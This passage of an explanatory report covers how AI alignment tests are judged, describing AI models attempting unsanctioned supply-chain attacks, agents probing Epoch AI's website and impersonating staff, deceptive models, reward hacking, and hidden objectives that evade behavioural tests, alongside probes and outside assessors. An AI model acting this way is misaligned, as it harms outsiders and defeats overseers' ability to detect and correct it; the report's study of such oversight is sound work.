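Some evidence points to real improvement. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back in AISI's exercises, they mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past the obstacles.

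Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Mythos 5 in about 23%. But in the replay of the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays cover only a single step, and the model had to continue from another model's actions, which it might never have taken. Replaying past conversations with ordinary users has the same weakness.

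Tests may also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of UK AISI's exercises, but in 89% of them it stated that the results its tools returned were fabricated. It might behave better when it believes the results are real. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions. AISI had tested the model before its release, without the safeguards that block hacking, and those tests did give a warning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

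Testing on real systems would avoid the doubts about simulation, but it puts outsiders at risk. In October 2026, agents in another company's alignment test probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

### What tests can't show about hidden objectives

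The models in these incidents misbehaved openly, and a suitable test could have revealed this. A model that deliberately behaved well whenever it might be under test would be harder to catch. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the kind of evidence given can't support it. They argue that a claim that a model has no hidden objective is fragile if it rests on behavioural tests alone, however good they are.

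Some arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and let *s* be the probability that the tests would expose it. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to

*h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *hs*).

If the probability that a model has a hidden objective is 10% and the tests would expose half of all such objectives, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. If the model can always conceal its objective, the probability stays at 10%. A clean result is therefore some evidence against a hidden objective, as long as the model can't always conceal one. But nobody knows what share of hidden objectives the tests would expose, and that share probably falls as models get better at recognising tests.

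Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims of this kind. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias and robustness, and to show that a model has a particular ability. Their argument does not undermine a comparison of loan approval rates, for example.

One objection is that society already relies on statistical evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. Another objection is that a developer can restrict what a model can do, so that it can't cause much harm whatever its objectives. They consider such controls useful but think they address a different question. That seems right, though for many practical decisions the question about harm matters more.

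Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They also cite an experiment in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding hidden objectives than a team without access to the data.

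Those are good results, but a 1% false positive rate is high when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses would correctly flag 950 responses in 10 million and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples. Tools designed to separate a model's internal activity into distinct concepts have done worse than simple probes in several studies.

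When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state. Outside evaluators usually can't do this kind of examination because companies rarely give them access to a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent body would reproduce three kinds of internal evidence on secure computers. They think part of this pilot is feasible now for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models. They would revise their position if testers began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

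### A shelved release and access for outsiders

A developer can act on a bad test result without knowing exactly how well the test predicts real use. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

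The decision not to launch the model is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It can't show that the tests were accurate, because nobody will find out how the model would have behaved with the public.

Outsiders with enough access can check a company's account against its internal evidence. METR, for example, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and read a private version. The public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

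The public sentence was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the situation. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

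Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

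METR is also investigating Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Its agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining training, tests and use within the company, looking for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

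Transluce's assignment bears most directly on whether OpenAI's tests predict behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the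 promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Because the access is voluntary, OpenAI can decline to renew the agreements when they end.
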